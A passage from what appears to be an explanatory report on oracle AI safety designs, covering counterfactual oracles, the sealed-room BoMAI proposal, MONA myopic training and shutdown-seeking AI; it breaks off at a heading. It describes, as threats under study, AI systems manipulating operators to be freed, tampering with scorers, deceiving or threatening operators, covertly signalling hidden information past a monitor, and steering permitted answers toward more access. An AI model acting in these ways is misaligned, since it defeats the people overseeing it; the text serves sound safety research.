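| Who receives the forecast | The operator | Only the scoring machine |
| When the episode ends | Before the operator reads it | When the profit is known |
| Reward | Zero | Higher for a more accurate forecast |

In the usual case, a manipulative message might persuade the operator to release the system, but the episode is already over and the reward is fixed at zero. In an erasure event, the system can still earn a reward, but nobody reads its answer. The design removes the system's incentive to print the dangerous output $e$ from Armstrong and O'Rourke's pessimistic model, but $e$ would still work if the system printed it.

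*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the two cases "read mode" and "reward mode", and draws them with arrows showing what affects what. For an ordinary forecaster, a path of arrows runs from the answer to the world and then to the reward. Read mode removes the arrows leading into the reward, and reward mode removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so neither contains the whole path. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines the two modes in a "twin network", which shows the actual world beside one where nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends only on the world where the answer goes unread.

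### Which forecast earns the most?

Let $F$ be the company's profit, $o$ the oracle's forecast and $E$ the erasure event. The indicator $I_E$ equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a reward formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true expectation. A common choice is the quadratic rule, $S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2$, which penalises the square of the error. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, the oracle's expected reward is

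$$\mathbb{E}(R) = -P(E)\left[\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E) + \big(\mathbb{E}(F \mid E) - o\big)^2\right].$$

The variance, $\operatorname{Var}(F \mid E)$, measures how unpredictable the profit is when nobody reads the forecast. The oracle can't change it, and can't change the expected profit $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$ either, because an unread forecast has no effect on the company. It can change only the last term, which disappears when

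$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E).$$

The best forecast is therefore the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. Suppose that profit is equally likely to be 4 or 10. A forecast of 7 is always off by 3, so its average penalty is 3 squared, or 9. A forecast of 4 is right half the time and off by 6 the other half, so its average penalty is 18. If the machine penalised the plain error instead of its square, every forecast from 4 to 10 would have the same average penalty of 3. That rule is not proper in this sense, because it gives the oracle no reason to report 7.

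Armstrong and O'Rourke also let the oracle make several forecasts in one episode, with a reward of $I_E$ times the sum of their scores. In a variant, the oracle gives the most likely outcome and its probability, and it earns more on average when the outcome it chooses is actually more likely.

Every question must have an answer that a machine can score after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. Likewise, if the foundation asks how Project B would turn out, it has to fund Project B after an erasure, even though it received no advice.

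### The 26-company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number $i$ made a profit of $26 - i$, so profits ranged from 25 to 0. If the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit was 70 per cent of that baseline plus 60 per cent of the forecast.

The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It predicted a company's profit from the company's identity, and it learned only from erased forecasts.

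For a company with a baseline of 6, a fully trained oracle forecasts 6. If people read that, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. To be right in public, a forecast $p$ would have to satisfy

$$p = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6p,$$

which gives $p = 10.5$.

| Baseline profit | Oracle's forecast | Profit once the forecast is public | Forecast that would be right in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
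| 12 | 12 | 15.6 | 21 |
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

In training, the network's mean squared error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on public ones, because a forecast that is exactly right when nobody reads it is too low by 30 per cent of the baseline when it is made public. If each company came up equally often, the mean squared error on public forecasts would settle at about 19, which means a typical forecast would miss by more than 4.

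These results follow almost directly from the formula for the profits, and the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone. The experiment is useful mainly to illustrate what the answers mean, and provides little evidence about whether the design would restrain a superintelligence.

The same numbers show how much can go wrong without erasures. For an unread forecast, the quadratic rule has the same best answer as another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's rules, $2Fo - o^2$. The two differ only by $F^2$, which an unread forecast can't affect. A public forecast does affect it. Under the quadratic rule, an oracle scored on public results would forecast 10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6. Under the other rule its reward would be

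$$2o(4.2 + 0.6o) - o^2 = 8.4o + 0.2o^2,$$

which keeps rising as the forecast rises. The oracle would do best by printing the largest number it could, however inaccurate that turned out to be.

### What does an erasure cost?

With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the staff get answers to about 99 questions in a hundred, and the system learns only from the remainder, whose answers nobody reads. A network that needed 1,000 scored forecasts would have to answer about 100,000 questions. The first hundred questions would have a 37 per cent chance of including no erasure.

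The staff could start by erasing every answer, then erase a smaller share once the forecasts are good. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design in terms familiar to machine-learning engineers. Supervised learning adjusts a model to match known answers, and online learning continues while people use the model. Unusually, nobody reads an answer while it can still affect training.

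Continued training helps because the world changes and old data become less relevant. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related method, in which people label a small random share of cases, each chosen only after the system has dealt with it, and train on those. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, they can't differ noticeably from the others, so good behaviour in training should carry over to the rest.

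A system that maximises expected reward can ignore the zeros it gets when people read its answers, since they are the same whatever it says. But in forum discussions of the design, one critic worried that a learning system given 99 meaningless zeros for every real score might learn the wrong lesson or nothing at all. The simplest remedy is to skip the training step whenever people read the answer.

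*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes erasing answers only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to work out what to say. The staff could then read every real answer, but they would have no real erasures to check that model against.

### Why not ask a second oracle?

Armstrong and O'Rorke forbid putting the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this.

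Take the company with a baseline of 6. If the staff respond to every erasure by asking a second oracle, which also has a 1 per cent erasure rate, they will read its forecast 99 times out of 100. It says 6, and the profit rises to 7.8. The first oracle's score depends on the profit after its own answer is erased, so its best forecast is now

$$0.01 \times 6 + 0.99 \times 7.8 \approx 7.78.$$

The staff wanted $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the expected profit when both answers are erased and nobody reads a forecast, but the first oracle reports $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$. It gives the same answer whether or not an erasure follows, so the error affects every forecast the staff read from it.

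In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the design, a reader asked whether the oracle could assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong answered that the oracle would then be describing a very unlikely world, probably one full of frustrated users. With five questions and a 1 per cent erasure rate, the chance that all five answers are erased is one in ten billion. He preferred to lower the erasure rate. At 0.01 per cent, the staff would go without an answer as rarely as if they asked twice at 1 per cent, but the oracle would receive training signals a hundred times less often.

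The same trouble can come from outside the foundation. If several investment firms ask their own oracles about the same company and each makes its own random draw, erasing one firm's answer does not hide the others' forecasts. Each oracle then learns from profits that the others have influenced. The firms could share one random draw, so that all their answers on a question disappear together, but competitors would have to agree to it.

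### Can the scorer resist tampering?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument holds only if the oracle can't manipulate the scoring machine. Critics replied that this just moves the problem, because the design replaces people, who were thought too easy to manipulate, with a machine and assumes that the machine is not. An erased answer could contain text that exploits a bug in the scorer to get full marks. The staff couldn't catch this by reading the answer, because reading it would defeat the purpose of erasing it.

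The defence is much stronger when the answers are numbers than when they are text. A scorer that accepts a number of fixed length, subtracts it from the published profit and squares the result has little room for bugs and is small enough for engineers to verify formally. If the staff ask for a research plan instead, the scorer has to judge its quality, and a program that can do that is much more likely to have weaknesses the oracle can exploit.

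The oracle must also reliably receive zero reward in the usual case, when people read its answer. Suppose that in an erasure event an accurate forecast earns 1, and one spoiled by a manipulative message earns 0.9. With a 1 per cent erasure rate, including the message lowers the oracle's average reward by only 0.001. The oracle would gain by including it if the message had more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting somebody to restart the system and give it a reward of 1. At an erasure rate of 0.01 per cent, a chance of about one in 100,000 would be enough. A lower rate therefore means fewer answers are erased, but the shutdown has to be more reliable.

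### An answer about a world where nobody read it

The forecast of 6 would have been correct if nobody had seen it, but the actual profit was 7.8. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, regards this as a basic fault. People who ask a question know that they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes they won't describes a situation they know won't happen. They consult an oracle because they want the answer to change what they do. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of forecasts that stays correct after people read it.

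How much this restriction matters depends on the question. Predicting an earthquake doesn't affect whether it happens, so the correct forecast is the same whether or not anyone reads it. For warnings, people may need the forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. If an oracle predicts that a flood will kill 200 people unless somebody acts, the town can evacuate and prove the forecast wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes this point about forecasts of future risks, which ought to be self-negating.

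The objection is strongest when the foundation wants to know what will happen if it follows the advice. A forecast that assumes nobody will read it can't account for a panic caused by publishing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests running a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy doesn't change the forecast, but it has to consider a world in which people do read the answer, so its judgement needs some other protection against manipulation.

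Some later proposals drop the random draw and ask a predictive model to assume that nobody will see its output. No answers are lost to the draw, but the hypothetical world is harder to define. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that if the assumption contradicts what the model has learned, any probability might appear valid. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a model told that they are ignoring it might infer that something strange is going on. In the worst case, it might infer that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and its output could then be dangerous to read.

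A real erasure device is better in this respect. The erasure happens 1 per cent of the time and has a harmless cause, a random number. But the device still leaves other predictors in the world. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that users probably have to ask about a world with no powerful AIs, which would be much harder to arrange with a random draw than an erasure.

### Will training produce the intended motive?

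The derivation shows what a system would do if it maximised this reward and cared only about the current episode. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, a reader objected that a system with long-term plans could put a dangerous message in every answer, and somebody would eventually read one, however high the erasure rate. Armstrong replied that designers set the oracle's reward function, so they can in theory limit it to one episode and train the system one episode at a time.

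Even if the designers reward only answers nobody reads, a trained system may not pursue exactly what they rewarded. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that many policies can fit the same historical data equally well. Some forecast what will happen in the real world, and others forecast what would happen in a counterfactual one. The staff may not be able to tell from past results which kind they have.

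The random draw gives some protection. If the system can't predict which answers will be erased, it can't save its manipulative messages for human readers. It has to include them in its scored forecasts too, and a message that makes those forecasts much worse will reduce its reward. But a small signal reduces it very little. Changing a forecast from 6.00 to 6.01 adds at most 0.0001 to the average penalty if 6.00 was the best forecast, and the penalty applies in only one episode in a hundred. A myopic system has no reason to accept even that. A system that gave slight weight to later episodes might, and training would put very little pressure on it to stop.

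Another comment under *Oracle paper* describes a motive that could survive even in a system that cares only about its current reward. An oracle that believes other oracles reason as it does might conclude that if it prints a message designed to free all oracles, an earlier oracle has probably printed one too. That earlier oracle might already be free and about to release the current one before the shutdown. Printing the message would not cause any of this, but it would be evidence that the earlier oracle had done the same. To rule this out, designers would also need to train the system to consider only what its answer can cause.

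LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is trying to keep such motives from forming during training. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would learn from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published forecasts would never produce a training signal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only by making many coordinated errors, and that very few possible predictors make the right ones. They derive the limit

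$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well in training, before training has favoured any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make dangerous predictors at most 100 times as common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in 10,000.

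This has the same form as the limit on a short answer list, and the same weakness, because someone has to estimate the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think both are small but have not measured either for a real system. They also allow that a predictor might contain a hidden process with its own aims, although they expect the errors such a process would need to be rare.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training would handle forecasts that affect their own outcomes. Drawing on earlier oracle research, it proposes asking the system what would happen if it gave a specified answer, regardless of the answer it intended to give. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure the system evaluates such questions accurately.

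### Messages from a future hostile AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke put no limit on how much a counterfactual oracle may write. This leads to an objection that applies even if the oracle has no bad motive. Suppose the staff ask it to predict the full text of a report that a research institute will publish in ten years. If the answer is erased, the scorer will compare it with the real report.

Suppose that, in the world where nobody reads the answer, a hostile AI takes control of the institute within those ten years. It knows that an oracle once tried to predict the report, so it fills the report with instructions for building a copy of itself. A good enough oracle will predict those instructions accurately. People will read them ninety-nine times out of a hundred, perhaps years before a hostile AI would otherwise have appeared.

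This AI can't change its own past. It would be working in a world where the erasure happened in order to influence one where it did not. Whether it would do so depends on how it makes decisions. The question resembles a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*, in which a stranger tosses a coin and asks you for $100 because it came up tails. If it had come up heads, the stranger would have given you $10,000, but only if they had predicted that you would pay on tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but someone disposed to pay does better on average.

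The danger grows if people use oracles all the time. An oracle forecasting a year ahead could pick up a message from a hostile AI, and its readers could repeat the message in documents that an earlier oracle was predicting. Through a chain of such oracles, the message could travel back decades, even if each forecast covered only one year. The participant who raised this concluded that people shouldn't use oracles that write long answers at all.

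Another participant called that too categorical, because using such an oracle might sometimes still be the best option. For example, a group facing a disaster next month might reasonably accept a small risk. The message also has to originate with a hostile AI that emerges in a world where nobody read the latest oracle's answer, so a group has less to fear if it thinks such an AI is unlikely to emerge within the forecast period.

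The discussion also produced a partial remedy, which is for people to stop using oracles for $N$ days whenever an oracle that forecasts $N$ days ahead has an erasure. After an erasure, there are then no later oracle answers in that period that could carry a message. Erasures are rare, so insurance could compensate customers for the wait. The critic accepted this as a big improvement, but it works only if everyone who runs an oracle follows the rule, and it does not stop a message from crossing a single forecast period.

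Shorter periods and shorter answers help with that. A profit forecast with 1,000 possible values carries only about 10 bits, far too few to encode a working program. But if the staff restrict the oracle to short answers, they give up its main advantage over an oracle that chooses from a list.

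## Can a sealed room remove the motive to influence the outside world?

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because it earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, propose locking the reader in with the computer until the reward is final. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), can print long passages of text, and a person reads all of them.

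### Inside the room

Suppose the foundation wants a research plan for its battery project. The operator enters a sealed room with a screen in the wall, and the door locks. The episode has a fixed number of steps, say ten. At each step the system prints a text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The text and the reply are both limited in length.

The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the system gets zero reward for the remaining steps. If the operator has been giving 0.8 per step and leaves after the sixth of ten steps, the system gets 4.8 instead of 8. Driving the operator out therefore lowers the system's score, and nothing the operator does outside can raise it.

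In the room Cohen and colleagues describe, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a Faraday cage around the outside, and types by blocking laser beams. The computer is in the concrete wall, out of reach. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, a mechanism erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

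The operator is there to judge the results, not to act as a guard, because many tasks, such as writing a good research plan, can't be scored automatically.

### Following the arrows

A causal diagram shows why the system has no incentive to influence the outside world. During an episode, arrows run from each message to the state of the room, including the operator's thoughts, and from there to the reward. No arrow runs from the room to the outside world until the door opens, and by then the operator has given every reward for that episode.

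Once the door opens, the operator can affect the outside world, which can in turn affect the next episode. A message sent in one episode could therefore raise the reward in the next, for example by persuading the operator to send in a colleague who gives higher rewards. A myopic system optimizes only the current episode's reward, so it has no incentive to try this.

The design needs a sealed room as well as a myopic system. If the operator could phone someone during the episode, a myopic system might still arrange for that person to interfere with the current reward.

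Cohen and colleagues call a system *unambitious* if gaining power in the outside world would not help it get more reward. Such a system would be an exception to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the claim that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek power because power helps with most goals. BoMAI could still have an incentive to gain power inside the room, where the operator controls its reward.

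### The reward in the computer's memory

The diagram shows what actually affects the reward, but the system plans using its own model of the world, which could be wrong. Cohen and colleagues identified one such error that would restore the system's motive to influence the outside world.

The computer stores the reward in its memory, and someone could change that memory after the door opens. The system might come to believe that its reward is the number later held in memory, not the one the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later raises the stored number.

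Experience may never correct this belief. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the number stored there has always matched the number typed. Both beliefs then predict the past equally well, so whichever one the system initially considered more probable will stay more probable.

Their remedy is to make the mistaken belief less probable from the start. BoMAI considers a vast collection of *world-models*, programs that predict what the operator will type and what reward will follow. Each program has two phases. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory, but during an episode it can use only $\ell$ cells. Before seeing any evidence, the system gives each program a weight

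$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\nu$ is the world-model. The weight also depends on which program it is, but the penalty on memory is what matters here.

A correct model can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and compute what happened there once the episode is over. A model in which the reward depends on later tampering has to produce that reward before the episode ends, so it must first compute how the operator will behave outside and what will happen to the memory. This should take extra cells. With $\beta = 1/2$, twenty extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million. With $\beta = 0.01$, three extra cells give the same reduction.

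*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) counts a program's internal states as memory, in addition to the cells. Otherwise a program could avoid the memory count by storing information in those states instead.

### Why it should become as capable as a person

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its most probable world-model and plans to get as much reward as possible in that episode. Sometimes a human *mentor*, who is not the operator, chooses the messages instead. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much the system expects to learn from it, capped at 1.

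Let $V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<i})$ be the expected reward in episode $i$ for a policy $\pi$, given the true environment $\mu$ and the history $h_{<i}$ of all earlier episodes. If $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's policy and $\pi^h$ is the mentor's, the Human-Level Intelligence theorem says that, with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{i \to \infty} \left[ V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) \right] \ge 0.$$

In other words, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to nothing.

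The proof relies on the system having only a finite amount to learn. Each time the mentor takes over, the system expects to use up some of that amount, so the chance of calling the mentor must fall towards zero. That chance can fall towards zero only if the system already predicts the results of the mentor's choices accurately. The system also learns to predict the results of its own choices. Since it picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

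The theorem assumes that the collection of world-models includes the true one and that the system gives some probability to the mentor's actual policy. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than any human, because people learn only a small part of what their observations could teach them. They present this as speculation, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Why it should lose interest in the outside world

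A world-model is *benign* if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that the current episode's messages have caused. The safety proof needs the *Space Requirements Assumption*, which says that any non-benign model must use more memory than the true one if it is accurate enough. In symbols, for a small enough $\varepsilon$ and any non-benign $\nu$,

$$d\big(P^{\pi}_{\mu}(\cdot \mid h_{<i}),\, P^{\pi}_{\nu}(\cdot \mid h_{<i})\big) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Space}(\nu) > \operatorname{Space}(\mu),$$

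with probability 1 and for every episode $i$. Here $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any future event, and $\operatorname{Space}$ is the memory that a model uses during an episode.

If $\hat{\nu}^{(i)}$ is the model that BoMAI uses in episode $i$, the Eventual Benignity theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\exists i_0 \; \forall i > i_0 : \hat{\nu}^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1.$$

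By making the memory penalty harsh enough, the designers can make it as likely as they wish that the system always plans with a benign model after some episode $i_0$.

The proof first shows that a harsh penalty probably makes the system stop choosing models that need more memory than the true one. If the true model starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all the models that need more memory, the chance that the system keeps returning to those models forever is less than one in 1,000. The system's chosen model also becomes accurate over time. By the assumption, an accurate non-benign model would need more memory than the true one, so the chosen model must be benign.

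The assumption is plausible because describing a room and the world outside should take more memory than describing the room alone. However, a non-benign model might describe the room slightly less accurately and use the few memory cells this saves to describe the outside world. Under the assumption, this becomes impossible when the model has to be accurate enough, but nobody has proved that.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in ten standard tasks for learning programs. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. Tasks with more variables describing their state generally needed larger networks, ranging from 8 units wide for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed only 400, so a task's difficulty matters as well as its number of variables. The comparison also uses unrelated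 tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding an outside world to the same room. Cohen and colleagues say the comparison doesn't settle the question and mainly shows that researchers could test the assumption.

### Before the guarantee begins

"Asymptotically" in the paper's title means the guarantee applies only in the long run. The theorem gives no value for $i_0$, so it does not rule out a dangerous plan in episode 3 or episode 3,000. It also doesn't specify how small $\beta$ has to be for a given level of safety. A harsher penalty could slow learning, because the true model needs memory too and would start with less weight.

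Cohen and colleagues argue informally that, in the early episodes, the system should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn this simple rule long before it knows enough to make an elaborate plan. This is reasonable if the system starts out ignorant, but less so if it has already learned from much of the internet, as today's language models have.

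In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a 2019 forum discussion, Cohen offered small cash prizes for objections to an earlier version. One critic argued that a guarantee about the long run is easier to get than it looks. Whenever the system acts on a false belief about its reward, the reward doesn't arrive and the belief becomes less probable. The system can therefore make this mistake only a finite number of times, even without a special penalty on memory, though a single mistake could be catastrophic.

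Cohen replied that his proof doesn't depend on the system trying dangerous plans and learning that they fail. He suggested letting the mentor control every episode at the beginning. He conceded that there would still be a period when the system might not be benign, though he thought it would have to be "confused to be dangerous". The critic was not convinced, and suspected that other false beliefs could cause the same problem as the false belief about memory.

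### Leaks through the walls

Even a benign model can be dangerous if the room leaks. Cohen and colleagues consider sound and other vibrations, particles of matter, light and gravitational waves, which they think are the only ways information can cross space. They also assume that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes, or control any particles that pass through glass.

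Vibrations are the hardest to block, because something solid has to hold the room up. The proposed solution is to weaken the vibrations in the support and mask the rest with random noise, to keep the information that escapes below a chosen limit. Some of the other possibilities are far-fetched. For example, the operator could in theory signal by blocking neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, but a human body stops only about one every few years.

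This covers only known physics, and an unknown channel could add an arrow missing from the diagram. A leak out of the room would bring back the motive only if something outside received the message and changed the reward before the episode ended. Short episodes would leave less time for this.

A commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* wondered whether the box has to work, as long as the system believes it does. A system that never tried to use a leak might never find out that it was wrong. But the designers would then be relying on a superintelligence to keep believing, wrongly, that its room was sealed.

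### A convincing answer and an open door

BoMAI earns its reward by satisfying the operator, so it will give a false answer if the operator finds it more convincing than the truth. In the forum discussion, Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the system truthfully answers "yes", the operator will leave for hospital and the system will get zero reward for the remaining steps, so it does better by saying "no".

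Cohen accepted the point and said that the system can do only tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room. That excludes "give the true answer to this difficult question" but allows "give an answer that sounds plausible". Christiano saw this as the main problem. He expected anyone relying on such answers to be left behind if other people had less restricted AI advisers.

Cohen and colleagues reply that deception by an unambitious system is not an existential danger, so people can keep adjusting the setup until the answers improve. If a plan is faulty, a team can go into the room with the next plan and ask the system for the best argument against it. The team should get better at judging plans each time. But this assumes people discover the faults and that no early mistake is too serious to correct.

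Cohen and colleagues later proposed two variants that should produce truer answers. In one, two systems in the room argue for "yes" and "no", and the operator judges the debate. Both systems lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither gains by making the operator leave early.

The other variant rewards the system for improving the operator's predictions. At the end of the episode, the operator reads about a possible event and states its probability, $q$. The system's score is $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. With $q$ at 80 per cent, that is about −0.22 or −1.61, so the system has an incentive to leave the operator well informed. The actual score is known only after the event, so the system chooses its messages using its own forecast of whether the event will happen. That forecast assumes the messages can't affect the event, so the system has no incentive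 to try to rig the result.

Whichever variant the foundation uses, the operator leaves with everything the system said. The theorem concerns the system's motives and does not limit what happens afterward. If the most convincing battery plan includes an unsafe process, the operator may take the plan to a factory. The system would not have planned a resulting accident, but it would have had no reason to prevent one.

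The system might also threaten to cause a disaster in the outside world, through the operator, unless it receives high rewards. Cohen and colleagues consider this a more serious concern than deception but not extremely dangerous, because the system can act outside only through the operator. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing outside. That works if the operator recognises the threat and can tell which actions to avoid, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the operator might serve the system unknowingly.

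Nobody could run BoMAI as defined, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with a huge number of alternatives. The paper that defines BoMAI compares it to minimax, a simple but impractical method for playing games like chess perfectly, which came long before programs such as AlphaZero. Engineers might likewise find a practical approximation to BoMAI, but they would have to check that the approximation was still unambitious.

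### Training a real model to be short-sighted

Researchers can already test some of the design's myopia in ordinary language models. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), describes training models to optimize only the reward for their next step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards for later steps, but MONA stops them from affecting the current one. To keep the model useful for long tasks, an overseer predicts how much each step will help and adds that judgement to the reward. In state $s$, the model learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

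$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the step leads to.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps combine to earn a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments they built so that this kind of cheating would earn a high reward.

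In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, then wrote poor programs that passed. Across ten training runs of each method, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones. The MONA models also tried the cheating strategy during training but did not learn to prefer it.

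The second environment is closer to the worry about hidden messages. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

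Under ordinary training, the model learned to covertly signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's, although the figures were identical. The monitor almost never objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

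The monitor may not have caused the concealment. The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged the model to mention nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

In the third environment, a simple program pushed blocks into a hole on a grid. It earned 1 point per block and lost 0.01 per move, and a camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block, so that it could score with both. The fully myopic version pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the program had to look further ahead to do well.

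These results show that shortening the horizon can remove a bad strategy even when the overseer can't detect it. But the language model's tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed every environment around a known form of cheating. The experiments don't show how well the method would work on a capable agent doing tasks with thousands of steps.

The source of the approval also matters. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome when a fixed copy of a model made the final decision. The model being trained learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. To avoid this, the foundation would need to approve a plan because it looks sound in advance, not because a similar earlier plan made money.

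MONA can't stop a model from cheating in a single step, for example by flattering the overseer. A one-question oracle has only one step, so MONA would offer no protection against a false but persuasive answer. It also doesn't guarantee that the model has no longer-term aims. It only stops this stage of training from rewarding them, and the model could have picked them up elsewhere.

MONA may also make the model less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest better monitoring instead of MONA for current systems, but they think much more capable systems may need MONA.

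### An AI that would prefer to be switched off

A myopic system is indifferent to what happens after its episode. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer considers giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. The AI would help people only if it couldn't reach the off switch. A weak system would therefore do useful work, while a dangerously capable one would switch itself off.

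The design has two sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one, which is deliberately easy to escape for any system with worrying abilities. The off switch is just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, so pressing the switch is much easier than getting out into the world.

For example, the designers could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. If the AI gained unrestricted internet access, or could talk a person into visiting the site, it could reach the switch at once. The designers would need a similar exit for every other dangerous ability.

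Conitzer gives an informal proof that this could keep people from ever building a dangerous AI, under four assumptions. Every dangerous system must have a weaker predecessor that can escape the inner sandbox. People must test that predecessor before building anything stronger. The predecessor must press the switch immediately, and people must then stop. The conclusion follows easily from these assumptions, but each one is demanding. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again.

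The goal could also cause problems. An AI that wanted to be certain of staying off might try to destroy anyone who could restart it. It might also spend its time looking for the switch instead of working, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up after a short search. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that technical methods for making AI accept shutdown sometimes have a high "safety tax", meaning they make the system less useful.

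Conitzer also discusses a stricter version of the sealed room, in which people see the AI's work only after shutting the AI down. The work could still contain something designed to trick them into restarting the AI outside its sandbox. An AI that cared only about what happened before the shutdown would seem to have no reason to include such a trick, but it might if it suspected that someone would look early.

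## How can permitted answers still shape events?

Even if the box is perfect and the oracle prints only true answers from the permitted list, it can still shape events without breaking a rule. It can choose among several acceptable answers, publish a forecast that changes the outcome it predicts, or influence what people ask next.

### Choosing among acceptable answers

The foundation wants an outside chemist to review its battery project. The staff give the oracle a list of 32 chemists, 20 of whom are qualified, and ask it to name a qualified one. The oracle names a qualified chemist who also thinks laboratories should give AI systems more freedom. Over the next two years, she persuades the foundation to connect the oracle to its laboratory equipment.

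The oracle's answer was one of twenty correct names, and the question gave no basis for choosing among them. The limit from the length of the list still applies, so by choosing the name, the oracle can make any particular outcome at most twenty times as likely as it would be if one of the twenty were drawn at random.

The staff could take this choice away by having the oracle mark every qualified chemist. A program would then draw one of the marked names and show the operator only that name. But the oracle could mark just the chemist it wanted, so the staff would also have to check some of the unmarked names and penalise the oracle for leaving out anyone qualified.

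### A forecast that causes a bank run

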